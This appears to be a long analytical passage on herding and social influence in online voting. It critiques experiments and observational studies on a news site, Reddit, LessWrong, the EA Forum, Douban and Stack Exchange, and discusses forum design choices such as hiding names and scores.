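The site did not sort comments by score, so the planted vote didn't move a comment up the page. Readers saw the comment in the same place with a different score beside it, and they voted differently. On this site, at least, earlier votes influenced more than which comments people read. The effect was still much weaker than in the cascade model, where two votes can determine all later ones.

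A score can also rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 10 of every 100 readers vote, 7 up and 3 down, for a net gain of 4 points. If an early vote draws attention to the comment and 20 readers vote in the same proportions, the gain doubles to 8. Taylor's blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* explained how the researchers separated higher turnout from changed opinions by observing the same users repeatedly. The planted votes brought out more voters, but there was little sign that they brought out a different kind of voter, such as unusually generous ones. The planted votes also changed the share of upvotes within groups of users. Taylor concluded that changed opinions accounted for a significant part of the effect.

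"Opinion" here means how people voted. The researchers didn't ask readers what they believed, so a reader who upvoted a political comment because of its score may still have thought it was wrong.

Planted downvotes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who apparently wanted to correct the score, and the two roughly cancelled out. The extra turnout probably helped scores recover, since most votes on the site were upvotes. Herding also depended on whether readers were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab's designers, told MIT News that "friends" tended to step in and correct the downvotes. If forums work the same way, a well-connected author will recover from an unfair early downvote more easily than a newcomer with no friends there.

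The researchers found herding in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but could not detect it in comments on economics, IT, fun or general news. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether a topic's subjectivity or emotional content might explain the difference. Claims about economics are hardly easier to check than claims about business, so these results don't support the idea that people herd most on claims that are hard to check, such as those about AI risk. Splitting 4,049 comments among seven topics also leaves some groups small enough that a real effect could go unnoticed.

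### Different results on Reddit

Watts wondered whether the site's generous treatment of downvoted comments was unique to it, and two experiments on Reddit suggest it was. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, ran a program from September 2013 to January 2014 that picked the newest post every two minutes. After a delay of up to an hour, the program randomly upvoted the post, downvoted it or did nothing, and four days later it recorded the score. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, added a parallel experiment on comments. Both papers subtracted the planted vote before comparing scores.

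| Experiment | Average effect of one upvote | Average effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | +25% | No significant change |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | No significant change | −37% |

These averages depend heavily on a few very popular posts. The median post ended with a score of 2. A planted upvote left that median unchanged, while a planted downvote cut it to 1. The upvote had a larger effect on high scores, raising a post's chance of reaching 2,000 points by about a quarter.

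Reddit's sorting may explain why downvotes harmed comments so much more there. By default, readers see only the top 200 comments under a post. In a busy thread, a single early downvote can push a new comment out of sight, so nobody sees it to correct its score. On the news site, an unfairly downvoted comment stayed where it was. Glenski and Weninger favour this explanation but could not test it, because they didn't record each comment's position on the page.

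The three groups of comments also differ in size by more than chance can plausibly explain. The program was supposed to choose each treatment equally often, but the groups contain 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Either the random assignment did not work as described, or some comments dropped out of the data unevenly, and those comments may have differed from the rest. The three groups of posts are almost the same size, so the results for posts are more trustworthy.

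In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) had language models play the participants in 30 simulations based on classic social experiments. The best model scored 0.847 when it only had to predict the direction of the human results and 0.453 when it had to act the experiments out. This is evidence about the limits of language models as stand-ins for people, and it doesn't resolve the disagreement between the findings from the news site and Reddit.

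### Seventeen posts on LessWrong

In February 2012 a LessWrong user said in a chat channel that the site's highest-scoring posts often had a first comment beginning with "Upvoted", and thought such comments encouraged other readers to upvote. Someone objected that a good post would attract both the praise and the votes. In *LW anchoring experiment*, the pseudonymous writer gwern (2013) tried to settle the question with an experiment randomized by coin flips.

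Gwern opened a second account, called Rhwawn, and gave it a normal-looking history of comments and votes. After publishing a post, gwern flipped a coin and used Rhwawn to comment either "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason such as "very interesting" or "not very interesting". Rhwawn never actually voted on the post. Gwern also invited eight other frequent authors to take part and shared the account's password with those who replied. The plan was to continue for a year, but gwern lost interest by September, after 17 posts. Their karma a month after publication was:

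| Planted comment | Karma of each post | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Downvoted" | 9, 11, 11, 16, 19, 20, 23, 33, 45 | 21 | 19 |
| "Upvoted" | 10, 19, 20, 22, 49, 50, 62, 120 | 44 | 35.5 |

The post with 120 points was by Yvain, one of the site's most popular writers. Without it, the second mean falls to 33.

A rank test, which uses only the order of the scores, gave p = 0.11, meaning that if the comments had no effect at all, the coin flips would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine. Without Yvain's post, p was 0.20, or one time in five.

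Gwern also fitted a Poisson model and got much smaller p-values: less than 2 in 10 quadrillion with Yvain's post and about 2 in a million without it. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events, and its variance equals its mean. If karma behaved this way, posts averaging 21 points would have a standard deviation of about 4.6, and posts averaging 44 would have one of about 6.6. The actual standard deviations were 11.7 and 36. Posts vary so much because they differ in subject, author and quality, which the model doesn't account for. It treats the 539 points as 539 independent pieces of evidence, although gwern and the other authors flipped the coin only 17 times. Adjusting the model for the real spread of the scores makes the standard error about four times as large and raises the p-value to roughly 0.06, or 0.13 without Yvain's post.

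Gwern still counted the result as some evidence of an effect, arguing that in such a small sample only a "grotesquely large" effect could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. This is fair, but small samples that do suggest an effect tend to exaggerate its size, so the doubling in the table is probably too high even if the comments worked.

A 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups, calculated from the logarithms of the scores, runs from 0.91 to 3.7. The experiment therefore rules out an implausibly large effect, such as an "Upvoted" comment making a post's score five times as high as a "Downvoted" one does. It can't rule out a 25% advantage, like the one on the news site, or no advantage at all. With scores this scattered, gwern would have needed nearly 300 posts for an 80% chance of detecting a 25% advantage. Every post also had a planted comment, so even a clear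 difference would not have shown whether praise had raised scores or criticism had lowered them.

The karma of the planted comments gave a clearer result. The "Downvoted" comments averaged about −6 and the "Upvoted" ones about 0, although both kinds were equally thoughtless. Gwern took this to mean that LessWrong is hostile to badly argued criticism but not to "fluffy praise". If this is generally true, critics have to argue better than admirers to get the same score. The negative comments' low scores also weakened the experiment, since readers are less likely to see a comment with a score that low, and these comments may have had little chance to influence anyone.

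### Readers who know about the bias

LessWrong users have discussed this research. Gwern's write-up quotes the abstract of the news-site experiment. Another user's post about the experiment, *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system*, argues that the bias would be worse on forums that sort comments by popularity, as LessWrong does. Results from Reddit comments fit that prediction for downvotes but not for upvotes.

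It is hard to say how much this knowledge protects them. One participant in the 2012 chat admitted to sometimes wanting to upvote something because others already had, but said they usually decided how to vote before reading the comments. People may misjudge how much others' votes influence them. Glenski and Weninger mention a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own.

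Even readers who understand the bias can correct for only part of it. Suppose two equally good comments have 25 and 20 points because one got a lucky first vote. A reader who knows about the news-site experiment can treat all high scores with a little more caution, but can't tell which comment got the lucky vote.

On LessWrong and the EA Forum, the automatic strong vote on authors' own posts works like a planted first vote, starting a newcomer's post at 1 point and a veteran's at about 8. Regular readers may know this and subtract the difference, but the ranking formula doesn't adjust for it. The experiments on the news site and Reddit planted only single votes, so they can't show how much an eight-point start affects a post's score a month later.

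The forums' staff could find out by removing the automatic vote from a random half of new posts and comparing the later votes. At LessWrong's 2024 rate of posting, collecting 300 posts would take a little over three weeks. If scores now vary twice as much as they did in gwern's sample, the test would need four times as many posts, which would take about three months to collect.

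## Hiding names and scores: what readers do when they cannot see who wrote

On LessWrong the author's name appears in bold above every comment, and regular readers often already have an opinion of that person. Well-known authors get more upvotes than unknown ones, but this doesn't prove that readers favour them for their names, because people usually become well known by writing things that readers like. Separating the two explanations requires showing the same comment to some readers with the name and to others without it.

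*Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) reports an 89-week experiment that hid some usernames on a news site similar to Reddit. Three of the four researchers had also run the planted-vote experiment. The software randomly showed or hid the username for each viewer and each comment, so two people reading the same thread saw different names missing. According to an early announcement, Taylor's *New Working Paper*, 5% of a comment's viewers could not see who wrote it. Over 6,400 people viewed nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 commenters, and the main analysis covers about 12.6 million cases of one person viewing one comment.

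On average, showing the name made upvotes and replies slightly more likely and had no clear effect on downvotes. But the effect depended on whose name it was. People whose earlier comments had been popular got more upvotes and replies when their names were visible, while people with poor reputations got more downvotes, fewer upvotes and fewer replies. Viewers also favoured commenters who had upvoted them in the past, and did so more strongly when they could see the name. According to the announcement, these results arose partly because names affected who voted and partly because they changed people's opinion of the comment.

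People voted faster when they could see names, which Taylor and colleagues interpret as a sign of mental shortcuts. A shortcut can be sensible, since a reader who knows that an author checks facts carefully needs less time to judge that author's next comment. We therefore can't judge the quality of a vote from its speed.

### What "28% to 61%" means

The paper's best-known finding is that names account for 28% to 61% of certain variation in voting. MIT Sloan (2022), where one of the researchers teaches, misread this in its announcement, which said that names explained over half of the variance in users' decisions to vote up or down.

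The researchers modelled the chance that a viewer would vote on a comment. Leaving out some terms, the model is:

chance of a vote = viewer's baseline + commenter's baseline + b × reputation + c × reputation (only if the name is visible)

Here b measures how votes change with the commenter's reputation when viewers can't see the name, and c is the extra change when they can. For upvotes, b was 0.424 and c was 0.163, so the name accounted for 28% of the total effect of reputation (0.587). For downvotes, b was −0.129 and c was −0.199, so the name accounted for 61% of the total. The researchers did the same calculation for commenters' output (how much they had posted) and for reciprocity (whether they had upvoted the viewer).

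| | Effect with name hidden | Extra effect of showing the name | Reported share due to names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation, upvotes | 0.424 | 0.163 | 28% |
| Reputation, downvotes | −0.129 | −0.199 | 61% |
| Output, upvotes | −0.207 | 0.127 | 38% |
| Output, downvotes | 0.060 | 0.064 | 52% |
| Reciprocity, upvotes | 3.055 | 2.495 | 45% |
| Reciprocity, downvotes | −0.934 | −1.183 | 56% |

Suppose a commenter's reputation improves enough to bring 42 more upvotes and 13 fewer downvotes from readers who can't see the name. The same improvement would bring about 59 more upvotes and 33 fewer downvotes from an equally large group who can. Seeing the name therefore has a similar effect on both kinds of vote, adding 16 or 17 upvotes and preventing 20 downvotes. It accounts for a much smaller percentage of the change in upvotes because readers who can't see the name also upvote these comments more.

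So the 61% is a share of the link between reputation and downvotes, and most voting has nothing to do with that link. The full upvote model, including a separate baseline for every viewer and every commenter, explains only about 7% of the variation in upvotes, and the downvote model explains about 4%, so names can't explain half of the variation in votes. Low figures are normal for models that predict single, rare clicks, and a slight bias in each click can still add up to a large difference in scores.

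The row for output and upvotes has another problem. The reported 38% comes from adding two numbers with opposite signs as if both were positive, so it isn't a share of any total. When viewers couldn't see names, commenters got fewer upvotes per view as they posted more, and showing the name cancelled about 61% of that loss (0.127 out of 0.207). MIT Sloan's statement that viewers are more likely to upvote people who post a lot is also misleading, because posting more still went with slightly fewer upvotes per view when names were visible.

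The other shares are uncertain too. Allowing only for the margin of error in the extra effect of the name, the 28% could be anywhere from 13% to 38%, and the 61% from 34% to 72%. The commenters' baselines also absorb any lasting differences between good and bad writers, so b measures only how votes change as one person's reputation rises or falls. Counting the lasting differences would probably make the share due to names smaller. On the other hand, the estimated share could be too low if viewers who couldn't see a name could still see the comment's score, since they may have followed earlier voters, most of whom had seen the name.

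Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, reran the original code on the original data. For votes alone, they found a range of 26% to 60%. Their full range starts at 15% because it includes replies, which the original range didn't; the original figure for the same calculation was 25%. The small changes arose because the software dropped slightly fewer incomplete records the second time. A different statistical model gave similar results. This confirmed the arithmetic, but since they used the same data, we still don't know whether names matter as much on other sites.

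The reputation results suggest that hiding names on a forum about AI risk would shrink a popular author's advantage but not eliminate it. Readers on the news site preferred popular authors' comments even when they didn't know who had written them. Those comments may have been better, or they may have suited the site's tastes, and we can't tell which from the votes.

### Counting votes from readers who can't see the name

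Taylor and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the influence of names while letting most readers see them. A site would hide authors' names from some readers and use those readers' votes as an additional signal when ranking posts. In their simulations, this improved the quality of the top-ranked content.

A small forum might struggle to collect enough blind votes. If 300 people read a post, one reader in ten votes, and the site hides the author's name from 5% of readers, the post would get one or two blind votes. To get 30, the site would have to hide the name from all 300 readers.

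Blind votes can still reward agreement. A reader who expects AI to cause a catastrophe can dislike a sceptical post without knowing who wrote it. Hiding names also does not make readers' opinions independent of each other. *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (Szymanski, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-phase experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans. In the second phase, some participants saw anonymous comments about certain opinions, and the comments influenced up to half of the opinions that participants chose.

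### When readers can see who voted

LessWrong shows who wrote a comment but hides who voted on it. A change on Douban, a Chinese online community with over 200 million registered users, suggests what might happen if LessWrong showed voters' names. Douban's discussion groups used to show only how many people had liked an article. On July 16, 2018, the site began showing their usernames too, with links to their profiles.

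Qian, Koh and Zhang (2025), in *From Anonymity to Accountability*, used the change to find out why people give likes. People who like articles simply because they enjoy them should give as many likes as before once others can see who gave them. Those who want to please authors or improve their own image should give more, and those who mainly fear looking bad should give fewer.

The researchers followed 911,791 users for 19 weeks before the change and 24 weeks after. Likes per user fell by 22.3%, which is consistent with a fear of looking bad. The drop was larger among users who had more followers or posted more. Most previous research had looked at real names, but Douban's users could choose any username, so people evidently protect the reputation of a pseudonym too.

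The change affected everyone on Douban at once, so Qian and colleagues had no unaffected users to serve as a comparison group. They instead compared likes with comments, which had always carried usernames, among the 405,795 people who both liked and commented. Likes fell relative to comments, so a general drop in site use is a less likely explanation, though something else could have affected likes alone.

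The articles people liked also improved slightly on four measures. Compared with the averages for the whole period, they contained about 11% fewer swearwords and 8% more Chinese idioms, and other users had shared them about 7% more often. The share of easy words, the researchers' measure of readability, rose by about 1%. These measures reflect politeness, style and popularity more than correctness.

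If LessWrong showed how each user voted, some people who privately liked a sceptical post about AI risk might not upvote it, just as some Douban users apparently avoided likes that could embarrass them. The pressure might be stronger on LessWrong, where possible employers and funders may be watching. Visible names might also discourage spiteful downvotes, but the Douban change affected only likes, so it provides no evidence about that.

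Public votes can also become favours. In *Who is Authoritative?* (2012), a study of the question-and-answer site Quora, one user admitted being much more likely to upvote acquaintances because they would be notified of who had upvoted them. Most participants outside Silicon Valley said they rarely knew the people whose answers they upvoted and didn't care who they were. *Excess reciprocity distorts reputation in online social networks* found that users of Slashdot, Epinions and Wikipedia rated each other positively more often than chance and shared tastes could explain. Secret votes make such exchanges harder because neither person can check whether the other has returned the favour.

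Secrecy has a drawback in conversation, however. The LessWrong post *FB/Discord Style Reacts* pointed out that readers had to write a reply to let someone know they had read a comment. The post expressed mixed feelings about public likes, which help people build trust but also help them form alliances. One commenter on the post predicted that reactions would make the site more toxic, especially if names were attached.

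LessWrong now has both secret votes and signed reactions, such as "Good point!", "Weak Argument" and "That's a crux", which means that the reader's other beliefs depend on the claim. According to the site's list, *lesswrong reacts*, the "Agreed" reaction tells people that a particular person agrees with them, which an agreement vote can't do. A signed "Agreed" from a famous researcher therefore puts an identity cue next to somebody else's comment, and later readers may see that cue before making up their minds.

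### Readers who choose not to see names

In 2009 a LessWrong user called Marcello wrote the "anti-kibitzer", a small program that hides authors' names and scores in the reader's browser until the reader presses a button. (A kibitzer is a spectator who offers unwanted opinions on a game.) Marcello soon reported being surprised that a few comments that had seemed to be by Eliezer Yudkowsky were by other people, and that some good arguments came from users Marcello had been too quick to dismiss as trolls.

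The site later built the tool into its settings, lost it in the 2017 rebuild, and now has an option to hide usernames until the reader hovers over them. GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading both forums, has a button that hides names and scores. A newer version of the anti-kibitzer replaces each author's name with a bar of a particular colour and style, so readers can still tell who is replying to whom.

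Tools like these change only what their users see. Everyone else's votes still determine the score and the order of the page. The people who turn them on are also unusual in already worrying about being biased. In the discussion of *Anonymous merit or public status*, a LessWrong user wondered about comparing votes cast with the tool on and off, but feared that this might reveal individuals' votes if only a few people used it. The post proposed hiding every author for some weeks and counting that period's votes separately. Another user replied that high-status authors on the site tend to write high-quality posts, so favouring well-known authors rarely leads readers to the wrong result.

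*The Forum should consider anonymizing names* (Charlie_Guthmann, 2022) makes a similar proposal for the EA Forum. It suggests making hidden names optional, revealing each name at a click, hiding names only on posts that argue for something, or trying the idea for a week. One reader supported the proposal after seeing decent but unremarkable posts by influential people get far more upvotes within hours than similar posts by unknown authors.

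The most popular reply, with 30 points against 12 for the proposal itself, was that names help readers decide what to read and remember who had which idea. In the second most popular reply, Guy Raveh argued that anonymous writers find it easier to post fringe or harmful ideas, and that outsiders will take effective altruism more seriously if its members put their own reputations at stake. This is a strong objection to fully anonymous posting but a weak one to the proposal, because any reader could still click to see the author's name.

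Hiding names is also difficult in practice because many posts reveal their authors anyway. Organisations use the EA Forum for annual reports, fundraising and job advertisements, and readers would recognise the staff behind them. On a forum about AI risk, regular readers would probably also recognise a well-known researcher's favourite argument. Journals that hide authors' names from reviewers have the same problem.

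By contrast, the EA Forum's official guide, quoted in *consider changing your forum username to your real name*, encourages people to use their real names because this helps the community bond, though it doesn't require them to.

### Names and scores after the comment

In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued for changing the page design. A reader of a LessWrong comment sees the author's name, then the karma, then the agreement score, before the text. Turner called this "unwise design" for a site dedicated to finding the truth, because readers learn what others think before they can form their own opinion. Turner was also distracted by the signed reactions beside the text, and wondered who had reacted and what the social implications were instead of reading.

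Turner mainly proposed hiding karma and agreement scores for a comment's first hour, so that one lucky strong vote could not attract others. The name and both scores would then move below the comment. Because readers can easily glance at the end of a short comment, the site would show its name and scores only after it had been on screen for a few seconds. Reactions would appear once the reader reached the end. Users could switch off some of these changes.

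Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that readers need this information before they start reading. Habryka reads perhaps 10% of what appears on the screen, and a comment with 35 points seems far more worth reading than one with 2. The site can sort comments by a hidden score. But it deliberately mixes low- and high-karma posts in its lists to collect votes on the less popular ones, so readers can't tell from the order alone what others liked.

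Turner answered that people could skim the bottoms of comments instead of the tops and scroll up when they saw a good score. The team thought this was too slow for long comments and for threads with many nested replies. The site's feed, which shortens every comment so that its end is always in view, already shows scores at the bottom.

Turner then moved towards a compromise in which karma would stay at the top to help readers choose what to read, while the agreement score and the voting buttons would go to the bottom. A reader who saw high karma might still expect a good comment, but would be less likely to assume that it was right. A member of the LessWrong team liked the idea of karma alone at the top and had tried similar designs, but none had quite worked. Moving the agreement score would take up more space and make it less obvious to newcomers that LessWrong separates approval from agreement,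 a distinction the team considers an important part of the site's culture.

Another disagreement was about early downvotes. A member of the team said they often "rescue" comments and posts that have lost points for no good reason. They cast a strong upvote, then often take it back once other people have upvoted. They can do this only if they can see the score. Without such help, a post that reaches −5 is hidden even from the page meant to list all posts. A single strong downvote from someone with 1,000 karma is enough to hide a newcomer's post.

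Turner doubted that hidden scores would do much harm here, because a good comment should recover once enough people had read it, and some of the downvotes might come from readers who honestly disagreed with the rescuer. The planted-vote experiment gives the team some support, since readers of the news site also corrected downvotes. But that site didn't hide low-scoring comments. LessWrong does, which is the main reason the two aims conflict. If it stopped hiding them during the hour when nobody could see the score, fewer comments would need rescuing. One participant suggested the simpler protection of collapsing a comment only after at least two people had downvoted it. By the end of the discussion, the team member was close to accepting hidden scores for comments on posts, but not for posts themselves.

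Two other users said a high score made them look harder for mistakes, one because finding a serious flaw would earn more karma and the other because the post might be misleading more people. Another user argued that trusting a reliable author is rational. Someone else replied that readers who vote on trust alone help create information cascades, and suggested either letting people see the scores or vote, but not both, or giving a different weight to votes from people who hadn't seen the scores.

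A reader asked why LessWrong didn't settle the matter with an A/B test, which shows two versions of a page to random groups of users and compares what they do. A team member replied that they had spent hundreds of hours trying to make such tests work and had learned basically nothing useful.

Even with 12.6 million views, the news-site experiment gave only an imprecise estimate of the average effect of names on upvotes. The estimate was 0.196, with a margin of error from 0.018 to 0.374, so the true effect could have been almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The experiment hid names from only 5% of viewers. Other things being equal, an even split would give the same precision with about 2.4 million views of single comments, or 48,000 visits to threads of 50 comments, but readers would find half the names in every thread missing during the test.

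Testing the effect of scores would disrupt reading less. One commenter proposed adding small random errors to the scores each reader sees, then checking whether their votes follow the errors. The commenter wanted to give every user a "sheep score" to discourage them from following the crowd, but the same data would also show how much visible scores influence votes across LessWrong. The true scores and the order of the page could stay the same, and readers could still tell a comment with 2 points from one with 35.

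## Stack Exchange: badges, early votes and place on the page

Researchers need access to a live site to plant votes or hide names. Without it, they can still study Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that publishes an archive of everything its users have posted since 2010. The network had 180 sites in October 2022, according to *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025). The largest, Stack Overflow, serves programmers and has over 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Others cover subjects such as mathematics, English usage, philosophy and politics.

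Users post questions and answers, which readers vote up or down. Each answer has its score on the left and its author's reputation and badges underneath. Gold badges are rare, silver ones less so, and bronze ones are plentiful. By default, the software lists answers from the highest score to the lowest.

*Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021) quotes the company's description of reputation as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". Reputation comes mostly from votes. An upvote on a Stack Overflow question earns the asker 10 points, according to *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026). Reputation also unlocks powers such as commenting, editing and voting. Users have traditionally needed 15 points to vote up and 125 to vote down, according to Stack Overflow (2025), and users with the most reputation have many of the moderators' tools. Once users can vote,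 their votes all count the same, whereas LessWrong lets newcomers vote but weights each vote by the voter's karma.

### Good authors and high scores

Gold badges, like well-known names, may attract votes, or the people who earn them may write better answers. A plain regression, which fits a line relating scores to badges, gives the same result either way. Adjusting for answer quality would separate the two explanations, but the archive's only measure of quality is the votes.

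Economists have the same problem when they estimate how much education raises earnings, because able people tend to both study longer and earn more. One solution is to compare people by how close they lived to a college. Suppose those who lived nearby studied for half a year longer on average and now earn 4% more. If living near a college affects earnings only through education, the extra half-year must have caused the 4%, so a full year raises earnings by about 8%. Distance is an instrumental variable here because it changes the suspected cause, affects the outcome in no other way, and shares no causes with the outcome. Data can confirm only the first condition, and researchers have to argue for the other two.

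*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) applied this method to the September 2017 archive of English (about 210,000 answers), the computing site Super User (529,000) and Math (1.16 million). Its instruments for an author's reputation were the total views, favourites, votes, comments and answers on the questions that author had answered before. One of two equally able authors may happen to answer questions that thousands of people later read, and so collect more upvotes and badges. If luck is the only difference between them, any advantage on the lucky author's next answer must come from the visible reputation.

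The researchers also adjusted for the popularity of the current question. They decided against using the number of posts an author had written, because practice might improve the author's answers as well as raise their reputation.

### How many votes a gold badge brings

On all three sites, Dev and colleagues found that the reputation number had a small effect, and plain regression gave a similar figure. Gold badges had a large effect, which plain regression understated by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. The estimates for Math were:

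| Signal | Plain regression | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Gold badges | 0.113 | 0.179 |
| Silver badges | 0.085 | 0.090 |
| Bronze badges | 0.108 | 0.110 |
| Reputation (total score of earlier posts) | 0.062 | 0.055 |

These numbers are not votes, because the researchers added 1 to each quantity and took logarithms. For answers with a score of zero or more, the gold-badge estimate means that:

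score + 1 is proportional to (gold badges + 1)^0.179

An answer that would get 4 points if its author had no gold badges would get about 4.7 if the author had one (5 × 2^0.179 − 1) and about 6.7 if the author had ten (5 × 11^0.179 − 1). The plain regression gives 4.4 for one badge and 5.6 for ten.

The same arithmetic makes the effect of reputation look larger. If the author's earlier posts had a total score of 999 instead of 0, the answer would get 5 × 1000^0.055 − 1, or about 6.3 points, which is more than it would get with one gold badge. The coefficient is low because it describes a proportional change, and reputations can differ by a factor of thousands.

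Comparing the signals has a more serious problem, because Dev and colleagues fitted a separate model for each one using the same instruments. If a certain rise in past popularity goes with 2% more votes on the author's next answer, 40% more reputation and 10% more gold badges, the coefficient is about 0.05 for reputation (2/40) and 0.2 for gold badges (2/10). Gold badges then look four times as powerful as reputation even if readers ignored the badges completely, because both figures come from the same 2%. Readers might also have recognised the username, since answering popular questions makes people better known. At most, the results show that an author's overall standing wins votes.

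Even that depends on whether the instruments are valid, and there are good reasons to doubt it. They are totals, so they grow with every answer an author writes. Fifty answers to questions with 10,000 views each give the same total as 500 answers to questions with 1,000 views each. The instruments therefore partly reflect how much practice an author has had, which the researchers meant to exclude. Some authors may also be good at picking questions that will become popular, or at writing for a large audience. Adjusting for the current question's popularity deals with the first skill but not the second.

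The five instruments give different estimates, which is another reason for doubt. If all five were valid and badges affected everyone's votes equally, each instrument used alone should give about the same estimate. On Math, without the adjustments for the current question, the gold-badge coefficients ranged from 0.153 to 0.234, each with a margin of error of only 0.002. If practice improves people's answers, the estimates are too high, and plain regression may not understate the effect of badges. The experiment that hid usernames on a news site is stronger evidence that a good reputation attracts votes.

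### Early votes and position

An answer with many early votes also moves up the page, where more people read it. Dev and colleagues estimated how an answer's score and its position each affected its later votes, measuring both when the first 5% of votes on the question's answers had come in. As instruments, they used the time between the question and the answer, and the order in which the answers were posted.

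| Site | Early votes, plain regression | Early votes, with instruments | Position, plain regression | Position, with instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.803 | 0.442 | 0.215 | 0.401 |
| Math | 0.802 | 0.359 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| Super User | 1.814 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 1.209 |

Plain regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. This makes sense because a good answer attracts votes both early and late, even if no reader looks at the score. Plain regression also understated the effect of position, by a factor of 1.9 on the English site but by only 3% on the Math site.

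These coefficients are hard to turn into votes because it's unclear whether they are on a logarithmic scale, which Dev and colleagues mention only for the reputation models. If they refer to ordinary votes, one extra early vote on English leads to 0.44 more later on. Dev and colleagues also number the top position as 1, so an advantage for higher answers should produce negative coefficients, but all of theirs are positive. Presumably they reversed the numbering before fitting the model, but the paper doesn't explain this.

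The coefficients fall as the early period gets longer. On English, the coefficient for early votes drops from 0.442 when the period covers 5% of votes to 0.289 when it covers 30%. Dev and colleagues conclude that the first few votes matter most, but some of the fall may be arithmetic. With 100 votes in total, a 5% cut-off leaves 19 later votes for each early one, while a 30% cut-off leaves about 2.3.

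Speed is a questionable instrument too, because an answer's timing may be linked to its later votes for reasons other than its early score and position. Experts may answer faster, and the researchers admit that adjusting for answerers' past scores only imperfectly accounts for this. Someone who answers late can improve on the earlier answers, or may write only because the others missed something. Late answers may also appear after most interested readers have left.

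Separating the effect of early votes from that of position is harder still, because the site uses the score to set the position and both instruments measure timing. Liu and colleagues conclude that this approach can't isolate the two effects. The evidence that an early lead helps is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much the score and the position each contribute.

Position on the page probably matters more on LessWrong than on these sites. The English archive has 2.4 answers per question, and Super User and Math have about 1.5 and 1.4, which means many answers have no competitor. In a thread of 50 comments, an unlucky comment can end up much further down the page.

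### Planting upvotes on Stack Overflow

Wachs and colleagues gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new Stack Overflow questions between June and October 2022, so they did not need instrumental variables. Their final sample had 22,856 questions, each from a different user. About 16,100 got no upvote from the researchers, 3,300 got one and 3,400 got two.

The planted votes made the questions more visible but apparently didn't attract other votes. After four weeks, the upvoted questions had about 16% more views than the others. Among questions that had no answer at the start, planted votes raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points. The estimated difference in votes from ordinary users was −0.009 (95% confidence interval about −0.03 to +0.02).

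An ordinary question gained only 0.07 votes on average, so that interval still allows for an increase of over a fifth. The result may therefore not conflict with the news-site experiment, in which a planted upvote raised final scores by 25%. The appendix also gives a puzzling second figure, a lead of 0.218 votes for upvoted questions. This is too small if it includes the planted votes, which averaged 1.5 per upvoted question, and too large if it leaves them out.

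The upvotes also affected whether people kept posting. Within four weeks, 18.4% of users with an upvoted question had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3% of the others, and 28.8% had asked another question, compared with 27.1%. A second upvote had no detectable extra effect. These results are less certain because about a third of the questions dropped out, mostly through deletion, and upvoted questions dropped out slightly less often. *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions* (Jiang, 2025) describes a separate experiment with 12,182 people that tested whether people contribute to gain reputation or to gain privileges. According to Wachs and colleagues, upvotes on active users' answers led those users to write 15% more answers.

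If early approval has a similar effect on LessWrong, votes influence who stays as well as which comments people see. Newcomers who agree with most readers would get that first upvote more often. The effect of a single vote is small, with about two more people in every hundred staying, but new users receive first votes every day.

### What the company has changed

Stack Overflow used to put the accepted answer, the one the asker had marked as the solution, at the top of the page whatever its score. Users had requested a change since 2013, and Stack Overflow eventually started sorting accepted answers by score like all the others. It offered other sites in the network the same option. The change has a drawback, because an asker has often run the code before accepting an answer, so the green tick can show that the answer passed a test, which a vote may not. However, the tick also stays in place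 when the answer goes out of date.

On June 21, 2022, Stack Overflow introduced an optional "Trending" order, which gives more weight to recent votes so that a better new answer can overtake an older one with a higher score, but it kept the plain score as the default (Stack Overflow, 2022). The company's research for the project found that, among answers with positive scores, about a fifth of upvotes came on the first day and most came after the answer was two years old. An early lead can therefore matter for years, because most voters see answers in an order set by much earlier votes.

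The company has also let more people vote. In October 2025, Stack Overflow permanently adopted "free votes", which let users vote before they have earned normal voting rights. These votes add nothing to the author's reputation, so newcomers can rate a post without helping its author gain privileges. During the trial, staff checked voting patterns every day and could reverse suspicious votes.

### Answers that nobody can run

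If readers rely on reputation and earlier votes mainly when they can't check a claim, these signals should matter least on technical sites.

The three sites only partly fit this prediction. On English, where judgements are more subjective, the gold-badge effect was twice as large as on Math. But the coefficients for early votes and position were largest on Super User, where readers can often try out a solution on their own computers. Comparing the sites is risky, because they may also differ in how many votes a typical answer gets.

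Liu and colleagues compared the 120 largest sites in the network. In their model, the chance that a vote is an upvote depends on the answer's quality, its length, its position on the page, and the share of earlier votes that were positive. Voters on the mathematical sites tended to side with the majority but paid little attention to position. On the politics and philosophy sites, voters conformed less and position mattered more. Mathematicians may agree with earlier voters because they have all read the same correct proof, which is hard to distinguish from herding in a model that infers quality from votes. The result therefore may not contradict the idea that people follow the crowd most when they can't check an answer, although it seems to.

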